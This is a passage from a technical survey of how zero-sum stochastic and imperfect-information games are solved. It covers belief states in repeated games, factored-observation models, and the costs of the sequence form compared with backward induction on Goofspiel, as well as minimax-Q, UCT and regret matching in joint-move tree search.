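- After bottom, the column player's probability for state 1 falls to ⅓. The row player now plays bottom for the rest of the game. This earns 0 against left, and ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0 against right.

The average is ⅓ per round. In state 1, the row player therefore plays top two thirds of the time after some histories and never after others, although the matrix is the same. The right choice depends on what the column player believes, which depends on how the position was reached.

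Aumann and Maschler proved that ⅓ is the best possible long-run average here. Let u(p) be the value of one round if neither player knows the state and state 1 has probability p. As Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues explain, the value of the long game is the smallest concave function that is at least u everywhere. The informed player achieves this value by splitting the opponent's belief p into two beliefs whose average is p, as the signal above splits ⅔ into 1 and ⅓.

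One signal at the start is enough if the state never changes. If the state can change secretly during play, old signals become outdated and the opponent's belief drifts back towards the long-run frequencies of the states. The informed player may then have to alternate between hiding and revealing information about the state. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) cites Aumann and Maschler's finding that the infinitely repeated game may have no value when both players have private information.

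### A model with observations

Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, proposed the factored-observation stochastic game for such situations. It extends a Markov game as follows:

- A world state describes everything about the current situation, including hidden cards or plans.
- In each world state, one or more players act simultaneously. Their joint action determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next world state.
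- After each transition, each player receives a private observation, and all players receive the same public observation.

Players do not necessarily see the world state or their own rewards. Each player's information state is the sequence of that player's actions and observations. The public state is the sequence of public observations, which is all an outside observer would know.

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, use dice to illustrate the difference between what a player knows and what is public. Two players each roll two dice, one in the open and one hidden from the opponent. Each player knows three of the four numbers, so six outcomes are possible given what that player knows. The public state contains only the two open dice, so it leaves 36 possible outcomes.

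In the two-matrix games, the row player privately observes the state at the start, and the public observation after each round is the pair of actions. Goofspiel needs no private observations because both players see the bids after each round.

The model separates public from private observations because it matters whether players know what the others know. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a traveller who would like a friend to pick them up from the airport. The friend knows this and would gladly do it, but if they have never discussed it, neither can be sure that the other is counting on it, so the traveller should probably take a taxi. Information is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Working out what is common knowledge can be hard, but the identity of a card placed face up on the table is common knowledge among the players.

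Public information lets a solver split a game into parts. Once the players have seen a public card, they all know that nobody needs to consider situations with a different card, so the solver can treat the rest of the game largely separately from those situations. The separation is incomplete because the players' earlier strategies affect which private cards they are likely to hold.

An older model, the partially observable stochastic game, already combined joint moves with observations but did not mark which observations were public. Marking them changes neither the players' choices nor the outcomes. Separating public from private information is now common in research. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses factored-observation games, and *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) divides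 each player's information into a common and a private part.

### What the conversion to a tree discards

To turn a factored-observation game into a tree, Kovařík and colleagues first apply the hidden-move encoding, which preserves the players' choices and payoffs.

The next step loses this information because a classical extensive-form game has information sets only for the player whose turn it is, and so doesn't record what the other players know at that point. For example, suppose player 1 places a bet, chance draws a red or black card, and player 2 sees the card and makes the last move. The tree is the same whether the card lies face up or only player 2 sees it, because player 1 has no later turn at which the difference would show.

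This leaves the value and the optimal strategies unchanged, but it affects a solver that uses public information to decide where to split the game, because only the face-up card is a public observation.

Kovařík and colleagues show that the missing information cannot generally be recovered. They give two games that have different public states but produce the same classical tree. Even where a reconstruction is possible, it can be misleading. For example, they follow a hand of limit Texas hold'em in which both players make only the default bets. A poker player would expect 12 public states, with a new one after each deal and each action. The best reconstruction method they know of finds five, and these do not match the rounds of the game.

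For this reason, poker programs often relied on knowledge of cards and betting rounds to decide where to split the game, which made their methods hard to apply to other games. Schmid, a co-author of the new model, writes in his thesis that work on search had shown that the earlier formalisms were poorly suited to the task.

### States made of beliefs

Recording observations is not enough to restore a state-by-state method, because the value of a public state depends on the strategies that led to it. In the first two-matrix game, suppose one round remains and the row player has just played top. If they play top only in state 1, the column player knows the state and the last round is worth 0. If they tossed a coin, the column player has learned nothing and the last round is worth ½, even though the public observations are the same.

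A public belief state fixes this by adding the missing probabilities. It consists of the public state and, for each player, the probability of each information state the player could be in. Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, a referee sees the cards and the players do not. On their turn, players announce their probability of taking each action with each card, and the referee picks an action at random using the probabilities for the actual card. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of both players' cards.

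If the players' strategies are common knowledge in the original game, the two versions are strategically identical. But the modified game has no private information. Its state includes 104 probabilities, one for each player and card, and a move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each card and action.

Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, shows how the update works. Kovařík and colleagues suppose that player 1 bets with probability 1/16 when holding the jack, 3/16 with the queen and 1 with the king. After a bet, rescaling these numbers to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80% for the three cards. An opponent who holds the king knows that player 1 does not have it, so they assign 25% to the jack and 75% to the queen. Every player can derive a private belief from the public probabilities in this way.

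In a two-player zero-sum game, each public belief state has a unique value, so recursion works again. For the two-matrix games, the public belief is the probability p of state 1. Let A₁ and A₂ be the two matrices, and let x₁ and x₂ be the row player's mixed strategies in the two states. Then

V(p) = max over x₁, x₂ of [min over y of (p x₁ᵀA₁y + (1 − p) x₂ᵀA₂y) + γ Σ P(a) V(pₐ)].

The sum runs over the row player's actions. The total probability of action a is P(a) = p x₁(a) + (1 − p) x₂(a), and the belief after action a is pₐ = p x₁(a)/P(a).

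Two undiscounted rounds of the first game illustrate the recursion's trade-off between immediate payoff and hidden information. In the last round, the row player has no reason to hide the state, and the value is the smaller of p and 1 − p. In the first round, p = ½. If the row player chooses the action that fits the state with probability q, where q is at least ½, the first round earns q/2. The column player then assigns probability q to one of the states, so the last round is worth 1 − q. The total, 1 − q/2, is largest at q = ½. The row player should therefore hide the state in the first round and use it in the second, for a total of ¾, compared with ½ from using it immediately.

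If neither player has private information, each public state allows only one information state per player, and its probability is always 1. In the equation above, this means setting p = 1. The belief never changes, and the equation becomes

V(1) = max over x₁ of (min over y of x₁ᵀA₁y) + γV(1),

which is Shapley's equation for a game with one state. With several states, the future term also depends on the joint action and moves into the matrix entries, as in the Shapley operator. Histories that lead to the same state have the same future and can share one value. Shapley's matrices are therefore the special case of this recursion in which there is nothing to have beliefs about.

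Splitting a simultaneous move into two hidden moves creates private information for half a round. Brown and colleagues use a version of rock, paper, scissors in which all payoffs double if either player chooses scissors. The optimal strategy is to play rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2. The three nodes after player 1's hidden move all have value 0 if both players follow this strategy. A search that looks only one move ahead cannot find the right probabilities from these three equal values.

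The value of a public belief state depends on player 1's whole mixed strategy. It is 0 after the optimal mix but −⅓ after an even mix, because player 2 can exploit an even mix by playing rock. Maximising this value over all mixes solves the matrix game. A model with joint moves gives the same answer without using beliefs in the middle of a round.

Belief states make both the state space and the moves larger. Even with only two hidden states, p can be any number between 0 and 1, so a program cannot list all the values. Each move must specify what the player would do with every possible piece of private information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calls such a rule a prescription and counts the deterministic ones. Four possible private observations and three actions allow 3⁴ = 81 prescriptions per player. Eight observations and four actions allow 65,536.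 In the 52-card game, the number is 3⁵², or about 6 × 10²⁴.

Zero-sum solvers do not have to go through this list. Brown and colleagues point out that the optimisation problem is convex, so iterative methods can improve the probabilities directly. They combined such a method with learned values in ReBeL, a program that beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The theory assumes that both players' strategies are known, which is not true of a human opponent, so they also developed a version without this assumption.

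### A football play with a hidden intention

The public belief can be very simple when private information is limited, as in the American football model of Ghimire and colleagues. The offence's only secret is whether a running back will push through the middle or the quarterback will throw the ball. Everyone sees all positions and movements, so the public belief is a single number, the probability of a run.

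Each team has 11 players, and each player chooses a two-dimensional acceleration at each of ten time steps. If each component could take only ten values, a team would have 10²² joint actions per step. Two teams and ten steps would give a game tree of size 10⁴⁴⁰.

The solution splits beliefs in the same way as in the two-matrix games, because under Isaacs' condition the offence randomises only to hide its intention. With two plays, the best split needs at most two new beliefs, and one action can lead to each. With I possible plays, the offence needs to randomise over at most I actions at a time. Ghimire and colleagues find the defence's strategy from a companion game, in which the defence needs at most I + 1 actions.

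The solver optimises the actions themselves along with the probabilities, but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths remain for the offence and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for the defence. Ghimire and colleagues solved the game in under 30 minutes on an M1 Pro MacBook.

In the solution, the offence conceals its play for half a second. A real play becomes clear after about one second, according to estimates in coaching analyses. The comparison is rough because the model's players are points on a plane and tackles slow them down gradually. Hexner's game, which involves pursuing a secret target and has a known exact solution, is a better test of the method. The laptop version reached that solution in five minutes.

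The reduction depends on the strong assumptions that only one side has private information, there are few possible plays, and movement involves no chance. If movement involved chance, the offence could no longer control the defence's belief precisely, and the equations would give only a bound on the value. The comparison with 10⁴⁴⁰ therefore measures the benefit of this special structure and does not show that recording observations makes every game easier.

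### Adding the labels to the tree

An extensive-form game can also include this information if its tree is augmented. An augmented tree has information sets for every player at every node, including nodes where someone else moves, and it groups the nodes that share a public state. Both additions predate the new model. According to Kovařík and colleagues, a definition of public states for general trees dates from 2011, and information sets for players who are not moving date from 2014.

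Kovařík and colleagues largely agree. They prove that every factored-observation game corresponds to an augmented tree with perfect recall. Conversely, every such tree comes from a factored-observation game, as long as no public state contains both a position and a later position reachable from it. They regard the tree as derived from the game rather than as an alternative to it.

Some algorithms do not need the labels. Counterfactual regret minimisation produces the same strategy on the factored-observation game as on its classical tree, provided each player's observations reveal the rewards received so far. The sequence form also applies to the factored-observation game.

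The labels matter to methods that split the game, and they have to come from the game's rules. A program can easily store who sees each card as it generates the tree, but it may be unable to recover this information if it receives only the finished classical tree.

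## What the hidden-move encoding costs an exact solver

The hidden-move encoding keeps the value and the equilibria of a finite game, so its disadvantage is the extra work needed to solve the game. Becker and Sunberg make the strongest claim about this disadvantage, writing that the generality of hidden-information models "precludes" methods from using the matrix structure of a Markov game. They cite Shapley for the structure but do not test the claim.

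In 2013, Bošanský and colleagues wrote that the sequence form "cannot exploit" the structure of these games. In 2016, Bošanský and colleagues made the weaker claim that sequence-form algorithms "do not exploit" it, which leaves open whether general solvers could. A better solver could remove the encoding's overhead if the weaker claim is true, but not if the stronger one is.

### A direct comparison on Goofspiel

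*Alpha-Beta Pruning for Games with Simultaneous Moves* (Saffidine, Finnsson and Buro, 2012) tests both kinds of solver on small games of Goofspiel. The players knew the order of the prize cards in advance, and the player with more points won. Backward induction solved one small linear program at each position. The sequence-form solver, which Marc Lanctot supplied, solved a single linear program for the whole tree.

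| Cards per suit | Backward induction: linear programs | Backward induction: time | Sequence form: time | Sequence form: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 109 | 0.008 s | under 1 s | 8 MB |
| 5 | 1,926 | 0.19 s | 152 s | 43 MB |
| 6 | 58,173 | 5.6 s | over 177 s | over 2 GB |
| 7 | 2,578,710 | 247 s | no result | no result |

With five cards, backward induction was about 800 times faster. It never needed more than 60 MB, even with seven cards.

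From five cards up, backward induction took about 0.1 milliseconds per position, so its running time grew in proportion to the number of positions. The sequence-form solver's running time grew faster than the number of positions. Going from four cards to five multiplied the positions by 18 and the solver's running time by more than 150.

### Where the gap comes from

Saffidine and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. One is that the sequence-form solver does not detect the regular pattern of information sets in these games. The number of unknowns shows how much this matters. The figure of 1,926 is exactly the number of histories that require a decision if the prizes come in descending order and play stops once the winner is certain: one at the start, 25 after one round, 300 after two and 1,600 after three. In this tree, each player has 1,926 information sets and 4,206 sequences, so the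 sequence form has about 6,100 unknowns. Each linear program in backward induction has at most six, the probabilities of five cards and the value.

The large program contains all the small ones, linked by unknowns that represent the values of later rounds in earlier ones. Backward induction solves the small programs one at a time, starting from the end, and passes only one number from each to the earlier rounds. A general linear-programming algorithm solves for all the unknowns together, and its running time usually grows faster than the size of the program.

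The sequence-form solver also needs more memory, because it has to store constraints for the whole tree. Backward induction can explore the tree depth first, keeping only the matrices on the path from the opening to the current position.

Saffidine and colleagues' other reason is that the sequence form computes mixed strategies everywhere, although many positions do not need them. This cannot explain the gap in the table, because plain backward induction also solved a linear program at every position. But methods that work position by position can save more time where mixed strategies are not needed. In the 2016 experiments of Bošanský and colleagues, BIαβ and DOαβ, which use serialised bounds to skip linear programs, took 0.64 and 0.69 seconds on five-card Goofspiel, while plain backward induction took 6 seconds.

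Saffidine and colleagues needed only 0.19 seconds for a five-card game, compared with those 6 seconds, so different implementations of the same method can differ in speed by a factor of about 30. The factor of 800 also comes from one game, one laptop and the solvers of 2012, so it is not a general measure of how much the encoding slows an exact solver.

A better sequence-form solver could also handle much larger games. Miltersen and Sørensen report in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* that researchers had already used the sequence form on simplified versions of Texas hold'em with roughly ten million positions each. Those games have private cards, so one matrix per position would not have been enough.

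Later experiments do not show how large the gap is with modern software. The 2016 study timed four versions of backward induction but no sequence-form solver, and cited Saffidine and colleagues for the memory problem. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) compares the sequence form with the normal form, which lists complete plans. On random games, the sequence form needed fewer variables in all but one configuration. This confirms its advantage over a larger representation but does not show how it compares with backward induction.

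### Trees and merged states

The Goofspiel comparison left out another advantage of Markov games. The figure of 1,926 is a count of histories, so backward induction solved the same state again whenever a different history led to it. A solver that works on states can avoid this repetition.

Suppose a game without chance events has d rounds, with m actions for the row player and n for the column player in each. The tree then has N = 1 + mn + … + (mn)ᵈ⁻¹ positions where the players choose. Let S be the number of different states, counting a situation separately for each round in which it can occur. The methods compare as follows.

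| Method | Linear programs | Unknowns in each | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence form | 1 | about N(m + 1) | the whole tree |
| Backward induction, depth first | N | m + 1 | up to d matrices |
| Backward induction over states | S | m + 1 | state values still needed |

In five-card Goofspiel with a known prize order, the players have a decision to make at 4,026 histories if play always continues to the end. These histories lead to only 226 different pairs of hands. If the players maximise points, the solver needs only one matrix for each pair, because points already won do not affect the best play. If only winning counts, the state must also include the score, so fewer histories share a state.

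The difference becomes decisive in the full game. Rhoads and Bartholdi calculate that 13-card Goofspiel with a shuffled prize deck has about 2.4 × 10²⁹ ways to play it out. Merging histories leaves

Σ j·C(13, j)³ ≈ 9.8 × 10¹⁰

matrix games, where j is the number of cards left in each hand and C(13, j) is the number of ways to choose j cards from 13. Swapping the two players halves this number again. Rhoads and Bartholdi worked upwards from small hands and kept only two consecutive hand sizes in memory. They used a computer with 160 nodes and 640 GB of memory.

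A sequence-form program for the same game would need more than 10²⁸ information sets per player. A computer could not list that many constraints, so no improvement in linear programming would make the program feasible.

This success depended on maximising points. Rhoads and Bartholdi left open how to maximise the chance of winning, which can require playing the same cards differently. Suppose the queen and king are the last prizes, one player holds a 2 and a 4, and the other holds an ace and a 3. Always playing the 4 on the king guarantees the first player a lead of at least one point over these two rounds. The strategy that maximises expected points plays the 4 on the king only 52% of the time, and gives an average lead of 12.52 points.

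Requiring exact numbers also makes a game harder to solve in either representation. Rhoads and Bartholdi computed exact fractions for games with up to seven cards, where the numerators and denominators had about a million digits. For 13 cards, they used rounded values instead.

### Play after an opponent's mistake

A sequence-form solution can also play badly once the opponent has made a mistake. Suppose the column player first chooses whether to stop, for a payoff of 0, or to continue to the matrix game with rows (3, 0) and (1, 4). That matrix is worth 2 to the row player, so the column player should stop, and the whole game is worth 0. If the row player chooses the rows with probabilities x₁ and x₂, the sequence form is:

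- maximise v
- subject to v ≤ 0 and v ≤ u
- with u ≤ 3x₁ + x₂ and u ≤ 4x₂
- and x₁ + x₂ = 1, with neither below 0.

The first constraint caps v at 0, and every choice of x₁ and x₂ allows v = 0, so the solver may return the strategy of always playing the top row. If the column player continues by mistake, they can choose the right column and lose nothing. Backward induction solves the matrix first and finds the even mix, which earns 2 after the same mistake.

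Both strategies guarantee the value of the whole game. But backward induction also gives an equilibrium in every subgame. Bošanský and colleagues note that, as a result, an opponent who makes a mistake can never regain what they lost by it.

Koller and Pfeffer had already noticed the problem in solutions from Gala. Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate it with a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a 52-card deck. Player 1 can end the game or offer $1,000 to player 2 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 1 should never make the offer. When Miltersen and Sørensen solved the game with Gambit's sequence-form solver, the solution had player 2 guess that the card was the ace of spades. That guess would win about $19 on average, compared with $981 for the opposite guess.

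Their repair changes the linear program so that neither player can completely avoid any part of the tree. Each information set must have a weight of at least εᵏ, where ε is a small positive number and k is the number of moves the player has made to get there. The solver then finds the limit of the resulting strategies as ε shrinks to 0.

In the stop-or-continue game, the column player must now continue with probability at least ε. A row player who mixes the rows with probabilities x₁ and x₂ is then sure of

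ε × the smaller of 3x₁ + x₂ and 4x₂.

This is largest when x₁ = x₂ = ½, so the row player again uses the even mix after a mistake.

A value of ε small enough to be safe in every case would have an enormous number of digits, so Miltersen and Sørensen keep ε as a symbol while they run the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. They also prove that a version of their method runs in polynomial time.

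The result is a sequential equilibrium, in which each player's choice at every information set is optimal given consistent beliefs about which node play has reached. It is therefore an equilibrium in every subgame. On a small poker game, their program found one in 6 seconds, while Gambit's method for sequential equilibria took 75 seconds.

The repair allows for an opponent's mistakes but not always for the player's own. Suppose a player can take 0 immediately or move to a later choice between 0 and −1,000. The method may choose to move on, since a player who then chooses correctly still gets 0. The repair also leaves the program as large as the tree.

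Newer experiments suggest that play away from the equilibrium path matters in practice. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) build a small tree model of a large game and repeatedly add strategies trained against an equilibrium of the model. In a bargaining game, this process approached equilibrium faster with subgame-perfect equilibria than with ordinary ones, provided they added strategies at a moderate number of information sets each time. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving* (2026) studies programs that re-solve part of a game during play. Choosing refined equilibria for these parts reduced the overall strategy's exploitability by more than 50% in some cases.

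### Splitting the tree at subgames

A general solver can recover the rounds of a simultaneous-move game by finding where the subgames start and solving them from last to first. Konicki and colleagues give an algorithm that does this with any method for finding Nash equilibria, keeping the strategies of solved subgames fixed. Excluding the time spent in the equilibrium solver, its running time grows linearly with the size of the tree. They tested it on a bargaining game and on a non-zero-sum game modelled on Goofspiel. In the second game, player 2 chooses after player 1 but without seeing player 1's choice, so the tree is a hidden-move encoding.

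In the encoding of a two-player zero-sum Markov game, each step requires solving only one round, in which each player has one information set and the values of the solved subgames serve as payoffs. The sequence form of this round has one unknown for each of the row player's actions, one unknown for the value, and one constraint for each of the column player's actions. This is the linear program of the matrix game at that position. A sequence-form solver that splits the tree this way therefore performs backward induction with joint moves.

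Software has long supported such splitting. Miltersen and Sørensen mention that users could ask Gambit to solve subgames separately. Since version 16.7.0, Gambit has also let programs list a tree's subgames and find where each one starts.

Splitting is harder when players have private information that lasts beyond a round, as in Guess-the-Ace, which has no smaller subgame. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) broadens the definition of a subgame to allow several starting nodes, as long as the subgame does not cut through an information set. Under this definition, the tree for rock, paper, scissors splits into the first player's node and a subgame with the second player's three nodes. The solver then has to account for how likely each of these three nodes is, which is unnecessary if it splits only between rounds.

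### Merging identical subtrees

A solver can also compare subtrees, starting at the leaves, and solve identical ones only once. This reduces the number of linear programs it solves, but it must still generate the whole tree, which would be easy for five-card Goofspiel and impossible for 13 cards. Saffidine and colleagues suggest adapting a method by Gilpin and Sandholm that shrinks certain games before solving them without losing any equilibrium information. However, simultaneous-move games do not generally meet the method's conditions.

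A solver with access to the rules can do better by recognising a state when play reaches it again and looking up the stored value instead of expanding another subtree. But it then needs a description of the state that leaves out irrelevant history, which a Markov game provides from the start.

### Removing dominated actions

An action is dominated if another action, or a mix of other actions, gives the player a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Removing dominated actions makes the game smaller before the solver looks for an equilibrium.

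Saffidine and colleagues do this inside the matrix at each position. Their method keeps lower and upper bounds on entries it has not yet computed. It discards a row if some mix of the other rows, valued at its lower bounds, is at least as good in every column as the row valued at its upper bounds. The solver can then skip the subgames that only this row would reach.

With seven cards, the method expanded 757,699 positions instead of 2,578,710. But checking for dominance also requires linear programs. The method solved over 4 million of them in this run and took 324 seconds, compared with 247 seconds for backward induction without pruning. Skipping some of the early checks reduced the time to 238 seconds, slightly less than without pruning.

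Another limitation is that an action can be unnecessary without being dominated. Saffidine and colleagues give this example:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **centre** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **bottom** | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The central entry is a saddle point, so the players can choose the middle row and middle column. But no row or column is dominated, so their method cannot remove any. The serialised bounds of BIαβ would both equal 3 and give the value immediately.

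Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, extends the idea to trees. To test an action at an information set, his algorithm assumes that both players try to reach that set. It then computes two numbers with linear programs:

- the most that the player can guarantee there without using the action
- the most that the player could possibly get after using it, with the opponent's help.

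If the first number is larger, the action is strictly dominated. Further programs handle ties. The procedure takes polynomial time, and a solver can repeat it after each removal.

Ganzfried tried it on a version of Texas hold'em in which players can only bet everything or fold. Each player starts with 169 strategically different hands. With stacks of eight big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), one pass of removal for each player left 84 hands undecided for one player and 70 for the other. With five big blinds, five rounds of removal left 25 and 16. With three or four, removal alone solved the game.

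The test is less useful for the hidden-move encoding. Its proof assumes that the opponent can respond differently depending on whether the player uses the action, which requires the opponent to see the choice. In a matrix game with rows (3, 1) and (2, 0), for example, the top row dominates the bottom row because it earns 1 more in each column. But without the bottom row the player can guarantee only 1, while the bottom row could earn 2 if the opponent chose the first column. The algorithm therefore does not detect that the bottom row is dominated.

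The mistake is harmless here, because the solver only keeps an action it could have removed. A solver can avoid the mistake by first splitting the tree into rounds and then comparing the rows and columns of each matrix directly.

### Which claim survives

In a finite tree, the encoding hides the matrix games from a solver that treats the tree as one large linear program, but a general search for subgames finds them again, so "precludes" is too strong. The weaker claim fits the evidence from Saffidine and colleagues, whose sequence-form solver did not run such a search.

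The encoding causes a more lasting problem when many histories lead to the same state. A solver can in principle merge these histories afterwards, but the tree may be too large to generate. If play has no last round, no complete finite tree exists.

Becker and Sunberg work on games with continuous states, such as pursuit, where two histories may rarely lead to exactly the same state, so merging exact copies would save little computation. Their program learns a function that estimates values from the state, so what it learns in one position can help in similar ones. This is a better reason to keep the Markov game than the claim that a tree rules out solving one matrix at a time.

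## Solving the matrices from samples: search and learning

The exact methods need the reward and next-state probabilities for every pair of actions, and few enough states to list. Often a program has only a simulator, or the game itself, and must estimate the matrix entries from the rounds it plays. In a single matrix game, the resulting error in the value is no larger than the largest error in the entries. Estimation is harder when the matrices are linked, because an error in one state's value enters the matrices of the states that lead to it, and the results the program samples from later rounds depend on strategies that are still changing.

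### Learning the entries through play

Michael Littman proposed an early method of this kind, minimax-Q, in 1994. It keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a, b) for each state and pair of actions. As Bošanský and colleagues explain, it modifies Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent, by solving a linear program to get the value of the next state. When the players choose a and b in state s, the column player pays r and play moves to s′, the update is

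Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [r + γV(s′)].

Here V(s′) is the value of the matrix game with entries Q(s′, ·, ·). The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new sample. The bracketed term is an entry of Shapley's matrix, except that it uses the observed next state instead of an average over all possible next states.

In the hide-and-seek game with γ = ½, a learner might know the rewards for finding the hider but still estimate both kinds of miss at 0. Its matrix then has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) and value ⅔. If the searcher looks left while the hider is on the right, the reward is 0 and the next round has a discounted value of ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. With α = ½, the entry for this miss rises from 0 to 1/6, which raises the value of the matrix from 0.667 to 0.706. Further misses on both sides move the two entries towards their correct value of about 0.42, and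 the value of the matrix towards 0.845.

Littman tested minimax-Q on a small soccer game on a grid, where a player who always makes the same move in a given position is easy to block. He compared it with ordinary Q-learning, which treats the opponent as part of the environment and settles on one action per state. After training, he froze each player and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning players lost every completed game against their challengers, while the minimax-Q players won a little over a third of theirs. An optimal player would have won at least half, so the minimax-Q players had not finished learning, but they were far less exploitable than the Q-learning players.

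Minimax-Q converges if the players keep trying every pair of actions in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. When positions are continuous, no table can hold all the states, so the program has to fit a function, such as a neural network, to the samples. The fit is never perfect, so each round of learning introduces some error.

Julien Perolat and colleagues (2015) analysed how such errors spread in Markov games with finitely many states, and Becker and Sunberg build on their work. The simplest version of the result follows from Shapley's contraction. Suppose each round of learning applies the Shapley operator with an error of at most ε in any state. The round shrinks the old error by a factor of γ and then adds up to ε. After K rounds, the largest error e_K therefore satisfies

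e_K ≤ γᴷe₀ + ε(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ).

The effect of the starting guess fades, but an error of up to ε/(1 − γ) can remain, which is 1 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. A strategy can lose up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the error in the values it relies on, or 198 in this example. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the whole game is worth at most 100, so this bound guarantees nothing. Errors stay bounded when the matrices are estimated, but with γ near 1 the bound is too loose to show that any particular strategy is good.

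### Searching a tree of joint moves

Minimax-Q spreads its effort over the whole game. Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on the positions that can follow the current one. It runs many simulations, each of which goes through these steps:

1. From the current position, choose an action for each player at every position already in the tree, using the statistics stored there.
2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree and estimate its worth, usually by playing random moves to the end.
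3. Pass the result back along the path and update the statistics.

With joint moves, each position in the tree holds a small matrix of statistics. The result of the search depends on the rule that chooses the actions in step 1.

The most common rule is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which made its name in turn-based games such as Go. It picks the action a with the highest

average payoff + C √(ln n / nₐ),

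where n is the number of visits to the position, nₐ is the number of times the player has chosen a there, and C sets how strongly the rule favours neglected actions. In a joint-move tree, each player applies the formula separately, ignoring what the other chose. In an example from Bošanský and colleagues, four simulations have tried each cell of a 2×2 matrix once and returned 3 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. The rows average 2.5 and 0.5, so the row player chooses the top one. Both columns average 1.5, so the column player faces a tie.

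How the program breaks such ties matters because the formula is deterministic, so the choices of two players with fixed tie-breaking rules can become synchronized. Bošanský and colleagues show this with the following matrix, where the row player should always choose top and the column player should always choose left.

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 0 | 1 |
| **bottom** | −1 | 0 |

Suppose both players begin with their first action. The payoff is 0, so both switch to the action they have not tried, get 0 again and switch back, seeing only the two cells on the diagonal. Each action's average payoff stays at 0, and each player ends up using both actions equally often. This even mix earns the row player −½ against an opponent who always chooses left. Breaking ties at random stops the players from always switching together, and they soon find the solution.

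In other games, random tie-breaking reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Bošanský and colleagues ran both versions for 100 million iterations on biased rock, paper, scissors, a game that Shafiei and colleagues had used in 2009 to show that UCT need not converge. Compared with rock beating scissors, paper beating rock is worth half as much and scissors beating paper is worth a tenth as much. The optimal strategy chooses rock with probability 1/16, paper with 10/16 and scissors with 5/16. When the program used the share of visits to each action as its strategy, deterministic UCT stayed at an exploitability between 0.5 and 0.8. Random tie-breaking reduced this to between 0.01 and 0.05, but the strategy still settled near the equilibrium rather than on it.

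More simulations are unlikely to remove the remaining error. UCT looks for the action with the best average payoff, which suits turn-based games because they always have a single optimal action. When the optimal strategy is mixed, all the actions in it have the same expected payoff against an optimal opponent, and nothing in the UCT formula keeps them in the right proportions.

UCT can nevertheless win matches. CadiaPlayer, a program that used UCT with joint moves, was the top-ranked player in the General Game Playing competition from 2007 to 2009 and again in 2012. A program can win a tournament despite its weaknesses if the other entrants can't exploit them.

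### Regret matching

Regret matching, the rule CFR uses to turn regrets into a mixed strategy, also works at the nodes of a joint-move tree. Each player samples an action from their current mixed strategy and measures regret against the single action the opponent just took. The next strategy gives each action a probability proportional to its cumulative regret, counting only positive totals.

This example again uses the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 4). At the optimum, the row player plays each row half the time, and the column player plays left two thirds of the time. Both players start with an even mix, and the table shows one possible sequence of draws.

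| Iteration | Actions drawn | Payment | Row player's totals (top, bottom) | Column player's totals (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top, left | 3 | 0, −2 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | top, right | 0 | 0, 2 | −3, 3 |
| 3 | bottom, right | 4 | −4, 2 | 0, 3 |

In the first iteration, the column player pays 3 and would have paid nothing by choosing right, so the total for right rises by 3 and the column player is certain to choose it in the next iteration. The row player would have earned 2 less with bottom, so neither of the row player's totals is positive and the row player keeps mixing evenly. In the second iteration, the row player gets 0 and would have earned 4 with bottom. The total for bottom rises from −2 to 2, and the row player switches to it. The column player then pays 4 and would have paid 1 by choosing left. Another such iteration raises the total for left to 3, and the column player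 starts to mix evenly.

As in CFR, the averages of these mixes approach the optimal strategies. Becker and Sunberg quote the standard bound for the version that averages over the opponent's mix. With k actions and payoffs spanning a range of Δ, the average regret after n iterations is at most Δ√(k/n), so cutting the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many iterations. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player's average regret exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies.

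A rule is Hannan consistent if its average regret falls to zero or below in the long run, with probability 1, whatever the payoffs. If the regret only falls to ε, the rule is ε-Hannan consistent. No deterministic rule is Hannan consistent, because an opponent who can predict every choice can make each one a mistake. Besides regret matching, researchers often use Exp3, which estimates each action's total reward and gives exponentially more probability to actions with higher estimates.

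In tree search, the player does not know what payoffs its other actions would have given. The version of regret matching that Bošanský and colleagues use estimates each missing payoff as the average of past results for that action against the opponent's chosen action. It also picks an action at random with a small fixed probability, so that every cell of the matrix keeps getting new samples.

### Why low regret at every node is not enough

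Kovařík and Lisý (2017) prove in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that a tree search with a Hannan-consistent selection rule at every node need not converge to equilibrium, even though two Hannan-consistent players do converge in a matrix game.

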